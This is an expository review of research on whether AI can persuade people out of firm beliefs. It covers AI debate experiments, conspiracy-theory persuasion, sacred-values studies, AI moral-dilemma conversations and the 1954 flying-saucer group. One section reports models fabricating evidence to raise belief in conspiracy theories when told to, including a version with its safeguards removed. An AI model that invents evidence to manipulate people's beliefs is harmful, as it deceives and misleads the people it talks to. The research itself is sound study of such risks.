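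The researchers then limited the AI to human speed, with messages of about 50 words that took about 92 seconds to arrive. This eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI exchanged more messages with each person than the debaters did (6.4 rounds compared with 4.7), so it was probably no more persuasive per word.

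In an ordinary chat, where nobody slows the AI down, it is superhuman in the sense that it persuades people more than the best humans can. But its advantage seems to come from how much it can write, and there is little sign that it found arguments too clever for a human to think of.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims a persuader makes. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far people moved. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly in how far they moved people. Participants' ratings also fit this account. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and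 of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but their ratings of feeling understood by only about 7.

The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims alone. It also doesn't show why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person, as when the man who believes the moon landing was faked hears about the rod in the flag. Or people might take a large number of facts as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the facts are.

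### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, the conversations no longer detectably affected how much people gave when they received a new £1 bonus.

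Some of the effect lasted for months, so participants were probably not just being polite. But 86% of the effect had gone, whereas the fall in conspiracy belief in the 2024 debunking experiments had barely faded after two months. The longer wait may explain some of this difference. Another possible reason is that people keep hearing new arguments about government policy, while few hear anything new about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. People may also hold on to the answer to a factual question more easily than to an opinion about what a government should do. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

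These figures can't be assumed to apply to religious faith or committed belief in a conspiracy. The experiments covered ten policies that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue for them persuasively, so they tested views that looked easy to change. Few participants would have lost friends or rethought their lives after changing their minds about one of these policies. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers.

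Persuasion in ordinary life also includes much that a 14-minute chat leaves out. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives the examples of building relationships, inventing new ideologies and shaping what everyone takes for granted, and thinks it is surprisingly hard to know how good AI is at them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects seen in experiments have not appeared in the wider world.

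### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), shows which changes to an AI system make it more persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, its instructions, what it knew about the participant, and its post-training (training that shapes how a model behaves, done after it has learned from a large body of text).

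| Change | Effect on opinion without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Newer post-training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | 8.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| The same selection, leading commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
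| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained another model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, and used it to choose among drafts. This made a small model, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need the largest one. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more persuasive, but the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power was 3.2 points, which is smaller than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o.

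Personal information added little to the models' persuasiveness. The models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. Similarly, in the election experiments, fitting arguments to a voter's values made no significant difference. But a model can also learn about a person from their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message moved people 6 or 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more. Conversations are also longer, which may explain some of the difference.

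Two psychological techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. In deep canvassing, the persuader listens without judging and swaps personal experiences. Flores thinks fear or loyalty keeps people from responding to evidence about some beliefs. If that were usually the case, we might expect patient listening to have helped. But on most questions of policy, there may be little fear or loyalty to overcome.

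The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. That is a large effect for a conversation of about nine minutes, although 58% to 64% of the effect of an ordinary GPT-4o conversation had faded after a month.

People vary widely around these averages. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 participants into two groups. Opinions ended about 4 points closer to the AI's side in one group and about 44 points closer in the other, where they moved sharply early on and then drifted part of the way back. Sorting methods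 of this kind can divide people into groups even when there is no natural gap between them, so the wide range matters more than the exact split.

### Whether a text conversation is too narrow a channel

Some people expect future AI to be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. A common objection is that intelligence can't make up for having little information and few ways to act. A chess program far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it starts without most of its pieces. An AI in a chat window is similarly restricted. Its information about the person is limited to what they have typed and whatever else someone has given it. It can respond only with words, and the person can stop reading.

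People often persuade each other by offering something besides arguments. An employer can offer money, and a church can offer friendship and a place in a community. Greater intelligence does not by itself give an AI any of these things. An AI could quickly convince someone that a sum is correct, because they can check each step. But if a woman stays in her church because everyone she loves belongs to it, the AI may have nothing to say that would outweigh those relationships. On this view, more intelligence stops making an AI more persuasive well before it can change every belief.

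Those who think superhuman persuasion is possible reply that this standard is too strict, because an AI could be far more persuasive than any human without being able to persuade everyone of everything. Some salespeople, preachers and politicians are already remarkably persuasive. Each succeeds only with certain listeners, but an AI that could imitate them all and choose the right approach for each person would succeed with many more. Language may also be a less narrow channel for influence than it seems. Religious texts and political manifestos have changed lives through words alone, and an AI that had given someone good advice for years could become as influential as a trusted friend.

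Sceptics doubt that skill explains so much of famous persuaders' success. A leader may have risen because people already wanted someone like them, and might have failed in another country or another decade. If so, an AI couldn't get the same results just by copying how the leader talked.

The experiments give the objection some support. Limiting messages to about 50 words removed the AI's advantage over champion debaters, while lengthening them to nearly 300 words added only 4.2 points. Tailoring the approach to each listener seems to help little, since personal information added less than half a point. But that information was only nine facts about a stranger, far less than a close friend knows.

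However, none of these models was clearly better at arguing than the best humans when it had to write at human speed. We therefore can't infer from these results how persuasive a much more capable system would be with the same 50 words. The results also don't measure the effect of trust built up over years, which on Levy's account might do more to change a deeply held belief than any improvement in the arguments.

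### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

Honesty matters less to an AI's persuasiveness than one might hope. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments they allowed it to make up evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

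The first experiment used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The safeguards seemed to make almost no difference, because the standard model also promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was instructed to.

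One participant had heard that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 49% confident it was true. The AI supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, the AI corrected the false claims, explaining among other things that the trails are ordinary condensation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

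This was an extreme case, but the average changed in the same direction. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a warning that the AI might have used false information, before talking to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they started. The belief was new and the correction came at once, so this doesn't show how easily anyone could undo a belief held for years. Outside an experiment, someone who spreads a false theory is unlikely to arrange a correction.

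Arguments for true conclusions produced very large changes more often than arguments for false ones. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. This may be because a false theory is easier to make plausible than to prove, whereas one good fact can sometimes disprove it.

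People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users moved less. Religiosity and political views made no reliable difference. This doesn't mean that religious beliefs are as easy to change as others, because participants discussed conspiracy theories they did not firmly hold.

The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence, but left their usual safeguards in place.

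| Model told to promote a theory | How often it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people who were supposed to hear a case for it ended up believing it less. A capable model can therefore refuse to promote such theories, though the other three models did not. Lying more didn't obviously make a model more persuasive, since Claude told the fewest lies of those three and raised belief the most. But the models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of lying.

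The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to publish it. The share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points after the AI argued for it. People seemed more willing to believe a conspiracy theory than to endorse it publicly, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. Nobody published anything, so these results show only what people said they would do.

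### What happens when the AI has to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, about two-thirds less than before, and 6% of its supporting claims were false, down from 23%. Its effect when it argued against a theory hardly changed, at 11.0 points.

The improvement arose partly because the AI did not really try in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory. It often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Even when the AI did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its earlier effect.

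The remaining effect shows that a persuader can mislead people without saying anything false. An AI could describe a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, to make an imaginary one sound likely, and a fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find little to object to. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 points in the third.

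In the 2025 project's political experiments, by contrast, the most persuasive settings tended to make models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, but in the most persuasive combinations of settings, about 30% were inaccurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

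The errors may have been a side effect of producing so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a mild test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign that false claims persuaded people more than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims.

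These results are compatible if lying helps persuasion more on some subjects than on others. Plenty of facts support either side of a debate about taxes or housing, so an arguer loses very little by being honest. Far fewer facts support the theory that the moon landing was faked. A rule against lying therefore weakens the case for that theory but barely affects the case against it.

We can't rely on listeners to enforce such a rule. After the contests with human persuaders, participants rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate and found a correlation of only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

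### Evidence, or the look of evidence

A reasonable person who can't check what they hear would respond equally to invented and real facts, because they can only judge how likely the source is to be honest. So if invented facts work as well as real ones, that doesn't necessarily mean people are responding to the look of evidence instead of evidence itself.

Suppose a woman thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and an AI argues for it. She assumes that a share h of AI systems argue only for what is true, and that the rest each choose a side by coin toss. If the theory is true, the chance that the AI argues for it is h + (1 − h) ÷ 2 = (1 + h) ÷ 2. If the theory is false, the chance is (1 − h) ÷ 2. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability that the theory is true is (1 + h) ÷ 2.

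If she thinks a quarter of AI systems are honest in this sense, h is 0.25 and her belief rises to 62.5%. If the AI had argued against the theory, her belief would have fallen to 37.5%. Either way it moves by 12.5 points, which is close to the changes in Costello and colleagues' first two experiments. She has not judged any of the evidence. In those experiments, the AI's side was chosen at random. If she had known that, she would have set h at 0 and stayed at 50%, unless she could check some of the claims herself. The consent form told participants only that some of the information might be inaccurate.

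This shows that moving equally far towards true and false conclusions is not in itself irrational, though it doesn't show that the participants reasoned in this way. If they did, they could still go wrong by judging a case by the number of facts. A human opponent would find it hard to invent 37 detailed facts during a short conversation, so hearing that many is normally a fair sign that the case has some merit. An AI can invent them in seconds, so the rule works much better with humans. People who use it now have more reason for the distrust of clever arguments that Scott Alexander described.

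The debunking results therefore show only that many people can revise a conspiracy belief when given what they take to be good reasons. Friendly conversation alone did not have this effect, so in that sense the beliefs responded to evidence. But the same people might have moved just as far in response to a well-written fabrication. Those who ended up closer to the truth did so largely because the researchers chose to have the AI argue for it.

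True arguments have a clearer advantage once false claims are corrected. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, people who had heard a case for or against a theory had a second conversation, in which an AI corrected any false claims they had heard. Those who had heard the case for a theory lost their new belief, while those who had heard the case against one stayed persuaded. A single conversation can't show whether someone's change of mind depended on the claims being true. A better test is to correct any errors and see whether they keep their new view.

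## Experiments on sacred values and moral convictions

The AI experiments described so far tested beliefs in conspiracy theories and opinions about policy. People also hold some values that they refuse to consider trading. When researchers described peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinians, offering money for a concession on such a value made many of them angrier, while a painful concession by the other side made them less angry. But some people who call a value absolute will trade it once someone describes the choice differently. The first experiments with AI suggest that it can change how people reason about moral dilemmas, though these experiments did not test religious faith or values that people had refused to trade.

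### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock thinks people refuse to weigh certain values against money because the comparison itself would betray those values. For example, a man who works out how much he would take to end a friendship has shown that he is a poor friend, whatever the figure. Tetlock calls exchanging a sacred value for money or other everyday goods a taboo trade-off.

For *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues asked politically active American students to judge different kinds of sales. Some were of ordinary things, such as food or a lawyer's services. Others were taboo and mostly illegal, including sales of votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers measured outrage on a scale from 1 to 7, combining anger, harsh judgements of anyone who would allow the sale, and a wish to shun them. Outrage averaged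 2.7 for the ordinary sales and 4.5 for the taboo ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo sales, but the 12 libertarians hardly minded, so the taboo depends on a person's politics.

Another 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In other versions, the director had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver.

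| What the director chose | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life over the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The money over Johnny's life | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| One boy's life over the other's | 4.4 | 3.2 |

People admired the director for thinking at length when he had to choose between two lives, but held it against him when the choice was between a life and money, even if he saved Johnny. This is a problem for trying to change minds through patient discussion, because someone who regards a trade-off as taboo may think that discussing it is already wrong.

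Tetlock and colleagues found a similar reaction to ideas about religion. They asked students to consider how Jesus's life might have gone differently. For example, if Joseph had left Mary, Jesus might have grown up without a father and developed another personality. On a 9-point scale of resistance to these ideas, the most fundamentalist Christians scored 7.4 and moderates scored 5.4. Fundamentalists raised no special objection to the same reasoning about ordinary people. They were also the most likely to say afterwards that they would do more for their church.

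Their apparent refusal to think about the question may partly follow from what they believed. If God planned the life of Jesus, an accident could not have changed it. One participant wrote that "God foresaw and foreclosed these possibilities." This belief would explain why fundamentalists disagreed with the suggestions, but not why they were so angry with the person making them.

### Peace deals with and without money

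Most research on taboo trade-offs had asked American students about imaginary choices in which they had no stake. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested people whose homes and country were in dispute. It surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the Palestinian students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

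All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers classed as moral absolutists those who said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim that Palestinian refugees may go back to their former homes in Israel. Around 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

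Each participant read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. The first contained only the compromise, the second added a benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, and the table shows one experiment per group.

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
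| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit made participants who opposed the compromise but were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. This happened even in two experiments where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money. The contrast between absolutists and others appeared in every experiment with settlers and students and is unlikely to be due to chance (p-values of 0.0025 or lower for anger and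 0.0065 or lower for violence, on one-tailed tests). Absolutist refugees also became more hostile. Ginges and colleagues show the size of these effects only in charts of adjusted scores, so their direction is much clearer than their size.

They give figures for the symbolic concessions, which made absolutists less hostile:

- Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell to 0.518 times their level without the concession.
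- Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell to 0.519 times that level.
- Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell to 0.25 times that level.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half of a group would support violence, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.25 gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20% support, while multiplying them by 0.518 gives about 34%. There was weaker evidence of an effect on the settlers' average support for violence (p about 0.06). Ginges and colleagues do not report that concessions lowered the students' support for violence.

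Participants who read about a concession were no more confident that the deal would bring peace or a Palestinian state, so a concession does not seem to work by making a deal look more likely to succeed. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) think the important difference between a concession and money is respect, because people take an offer of money as an insult. In 2005 they asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. People found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and 1 million less acceptable still. A large payment would suggest that the bomber had acted for money.

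The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured what people said, including how much violent opposition they expected from their own side. It is harder to know what people would do if a government made a real offer. The anger is also weak evidence of how people respond to argument. Factual corrections rarely produce a backfire effect, so people were probably angry because someone tried to buy a sacred value, which an AI that only offers reasons does not have to do.

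### What brain scans can show

People might call a value priceless because it sounds good, so Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered real money to 43 people, 32 of whom had their brains scanned during the earlier stages. Participants chose between pairs of statements such as "You believe in God" and "You do not believe in God", or "You are a Coke drinker" and "You are a Pepsi drinker". Later they could name a price, from $1 to $100, for signing a document that stated the opposite of their choice, or refuse to sell. A roll of the dice decided which sales went through, under rules that gave participants no reason to exaggerate their price.

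On average, people offered to sell 59% of their answers in the auction, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. They were more willing to sell than they had said they would be when the money was hypothetical. But they had then been asked about larger commitments, such as disavowing their belief in God for the rest of their lives, whereas the auction required only a signature. Someone who refused $100 for a signature might also still accept $1 million.

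The left temporoparietal junction and left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex were more active when people read statements that they later refused to sell. Earlier studies had linked these brain areas to judging right and wrong and to recalling rules. Berns and colleagues conclude that people treat a sacred value as a rule to look up, without weighing costs and benefits. This inference is weak because the same areas also help people use language and work out what others believe, so activity there can't show which of these things a person was doing.

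Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned a much more committed group. They recruited 30 supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, through fieldwork with 146 men in Barcelona's Pakistani community. The supporters rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values, such as a ban on caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad. Their average was 6.6 out of 7 for values they held sacred and 3.8 for others, and they answered faster about the sacred ones. Brain areas that other studies associate with calculation and self-control were less active when they rated sacred values.

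Both teams think people calculate less about sacred values, but they base this on different brain areas. Hamid and colleagues found no area that was more active for sacred values. They suggest their results differed from Berns and colleagues' because their own participants made ratings, while those in the other study only read. Hamid and colleagues had no comparison group of less radical men. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a later review, warns that findings from people chosen for their extremism may not apply to others.

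Even conclusive evidence that people follow rules instead of weighing costs and benefits would not show that they can't change their minds. For example, a driver who stops at a red light is following a rule, but will drive on if a police officer explains that the light is broken.

### What other people think

Hamid and colleagues also tested whether other people's opinions could influence the same men. They showed each man his earlier ratings alongside invented averages, which they presented as the opinions of Barcelona's Pakistani community. When an average was two points lower than a man's own rating, he tended to give a lower rating afterwards. The researchers found no sign that this worked less well for sacred values, even though low averages on those values made the men angrier.

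The men may have cared about the values as much as ever and only become less willing to die for them. Hamid and colleagues point out that former extremists more often lose the motivation to fight for their beliefs than the beliefs themselves. Of the 18 men they reached six months later, most still held the same values sacred. The researchers did not try reasoning with the men, so we can't say that peers succeeded where argument would have failed. They also measured the change only once, right after the scan, and used deception to produce it. Telling people what their neighbours actually think would be more honest, but it would help only if the neighbours are less willing to fight.

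The psychologist Linda Skitka studies a wider group of attitudes, which she calls moral convictions, that people connect with their basic sense of right and wrong. If two people oppose a tax equally strongly, one because it would cost him money and the other because she thinks it is theft, only the second has a moral conviction about it. Skitka usually identifies them by asking people how closely an attitude reflects their core moral beliefs.

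Skitka and her colleagues surveyed Americans about assisted suicide around the time of a 2006 Supreme Court ruling on it. People with stronger moral convictions on the subject trusted the Court less to decide it, whereas people with stronger religious convictions trusted it more. In another experiment, opponents of torture joined what they believed was an online discussion with people who supported it. Those who held their opposition more strongly as a moral conviction conformed less to the majority. Neither result proves that moral conviction caused the resistance, because researchers can't assign convictions at random.

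The torture experiment and the one in Barcelona applied different kinds of pressure, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the torture experiment, strangers disagreed with participants about what was right, whereas the men in Barcelona learned that their own community would sacrifice less for values it might still share. An AI that reports what most people think may therefore have little effect on a moral conviction. Religious believers could be more open to an appeal to an authority they accept.

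### When people trade after all

Atran and Axelrod report that many policymakers consider all sacred values "pseudo-sacred", because nobody can spend all their time and money on one value. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, finds that taboo trade-offs outrage people, but that people often give way when someone presents the trade-off as routine or tragic. In a tragic trade-off, both sides are sacred. For example, selling a kidney sounds like exchanging part of the body for cash, but it can be presented as saving a patient who would otherwise die on a waiting list.

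The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* describes how Tetlock tested whether people's objections to markets for organs and adoptions depended on the consequences. About 90% of respondents were opposed. They feared that the rich would get everything and that the poor would sell out of desperation, or they thought there might be other solutions. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. 60% were still opposed. Many people's objections therefore depended on the consequences, but most people's did not, unless they had other worries that Tetlock hadn't addressed.

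The size of the benefit can matter too. Elias, Lacetera and Macis, in *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, asked people how many more transplants would justify paying kidney donors. The median respondent would support payments by a public agency for a rise of six percentage points in the yearly supply of kidneys, but would accept private sales only for a rise of thirty points. The difference came from concern about fairness. The median describes respondents who were willing to bargain and is a poor guide to those who rejected payment whatever the benefit.

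The same caution applies to *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, a study of representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Both groups valued 55 of 256 possible peace deals above the existing situation. The most popular deals combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and the release of prisoners, with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These results are more hopeful than the absolutists' anger suggests, but an average over a whole population can favour a deal that a committed minority would fight to prevent.

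People can also keep a sacred value and change what they think it requires. Atran and Axelrod recommend looking for ambiguity in a value, or for outdated claims that its holders could drop. They quote Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who visited Israel in 1977. Sadat had come to see making peace as a duty in itself, and wrote that he regarded his mission as "truly sacred".

Careful reasoning about trade-offs may appeal mainly to people who are already torn. In another of Tetlock's studies, students judged politicians who gave different justifications for their positions on abortion. When a politician acknowledged that the choice was complex, supporters trusted them less and opponents' views of them hardly improved. Only deeply ambivalent students preferred this approach. An AI that sets out both sides of a moral question might likewise lose the trust of people who think the question has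 only one side.

### When an argument has nothing to refute

Tetlock and colleagues show why facts may make no difference to a moral objection. They had people set insurance prices using figures on the risk in different areas. Some participants then learned that the riskier areas were largely Black. Liberals lowered their average price by $190, while everyone else lowered theirs by $22. The liberals were no more likely than others to dispute the figures or to claim that equal prices would be more profitable. They thought using the figures would be wrong even if the figures were accurate.

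An AI could give these people many facts about insurance risk without changing their minds, because they already accept the facts. They disagree about whether it is right to act on them, so they aren't ignoring evidence when they keep their view.

Argument can still change what people decide to do about a sacred belief without changing the belief. Someone might point out to the family with the holy land that their village has no clinic and that the land is the only place to build one. The family may then have to choose between the land and their neighbours' lives, both of which they hold sacred. If they decide to sell while still believing that the land is holy, a researcher who asked only about that belief would record no change.

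An arguer can also appeal to consistency. If the family once let the government build a road across the land, they may need to explain why a clinic is worse. The appeal is rational persuasion if the comparison is fair. But the family might answer that allowing the road was a mistake, and no further fact would prove them wrong.

### AI conversations about moral dilemmas

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether AI could change the principles people use to make moral decisions. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and another to seek the best overall outcome. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the versions and decided after each conversation whether the action in the dilemma was acceptable.

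In 10 of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a large benefit, so a rule against harm favoured refusing and concern for outcomes favoured acting. In the other 10, the benefit was too small to justify the harm, so both favoured refusing. Comparing the answers gives a separate score for each way of thinking. Let U be the chance that a person decides by outcomes, and D the chance that they refuse on principle when they don't decide by outcomes. Their chance of refusing should then be U + (1 − U) × D when the benefit is small, and (1 − U) × D when it is large. Someone who refuses in 9 of the small-benefit dilemmas and 5 of the large-benefit ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

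In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with an AI a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The table gives standardised scores, where a difference of 1 is roughly the typical spread between people.

| AI's approach | Score measured | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rules | Reliance on rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
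| Best outcome | Reliance on outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

These are large changes, and more than 70% of each remained after two weeks. In each group, the score for the other way of thinking did not change significantly. But participants later answered the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered the AI's verdict without adopting its principles.

The second experiment tested whether the change spread to other questions. After discussing the dilemmas with one of the AIs, or answering them alone, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that the AI had not mentioned. The AI that argued from rules made people rely more on rules, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that this lowered their willingness to vote for each of the policies. For abortion rights, the estimated fall in agreement was about half a point on a 7-point scale. People seem to have become warier of any new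 policy that might do harm. They had not simply moved to the left or right, since the proposals included both abortion rights and the death penalty. The AI that argued from outcomes had no such effect on any policy, perhaps because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy would do.

These estimates cover only the part of the effect that passes through a person's score for rules or outcomes, so the total change in support may differ. The control group had no conversation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of discussing dilemmas at length.

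Other conversations have had much less effect. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people consider one of 50 controversial topics, either by debating a chatbot or by reading a statement. Their opinions barely changed. The chatbot's position changed more, moving towards the views of the person it was debating, so the study can't show how far a chatbot that kept its position would move people.

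Neither team tested religious faith or selected people who had refused to trade a value. Many of Lyu and colleagues' participants may have had no settled view about the dilemmas before the researchers asked about them. A churchgoer has usually had years to think about God, and has a community that shares her faith. To learn how AI argument affects a belief like hers, researchers would need to find out beforehand what she refuses to compromise on, compare the argument with an unrelated conversation, and ask months later what she believes and how she lives.

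## Case histories of believers who kept or left their faith

Losing a faith can take years, but experiments on persuasion rarely follow people for more than a few months, so researchers have instead joined religious groups or asked people afterwards why they left. For decades the most famous case was a flying-saucer group whose faith supposedly grew stronger when its prophecy failed in 1954. The researchers' own files now show that the group soon dropped the prophecy and broke up. Americans who leave their childhood religion most often say that they stopped believing what it taught, but former Christians who write about leaving seldom credit anyone outside the faith with changing their minds.

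### The flying-saucer prophecy of 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her and her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The university forced Charles out shortly before the flood was due because he had been trying to convert his student patients.

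The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes how the group waited through the night for saucers that never came. Early in the morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves.

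The psychologists argued that people who are deeply invested in a belief and have the support of fellow believers will keep it after events prove it wrong, and will seek converts to reassure themselves. In 1957 Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and Martin's group became its classic illustration. Festinger and his colleagues hinted that the zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion might have the same explanation. If they were right, refuting committed believers could strengthen their belief, and a better arguer would strengthen it further.

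### What the group actually did

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this story against UFO magazines of the time and Festinger's papers, including a recently unsealed box. He concludes that the group had been seeking converts all along and that its belief in the prophecy did not last.

Martin's messages had been telling her to spread the news since April 1954. Charles Laughead sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of them had printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a UFO magazine, with a sequel in October. The psychologists also judged similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the psychologists placed this in a period of little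 recruiting. On 18 December, after the aliens had failed to arrive for the first time, Martin spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and the psychologists used this as an example of how the group recruited.

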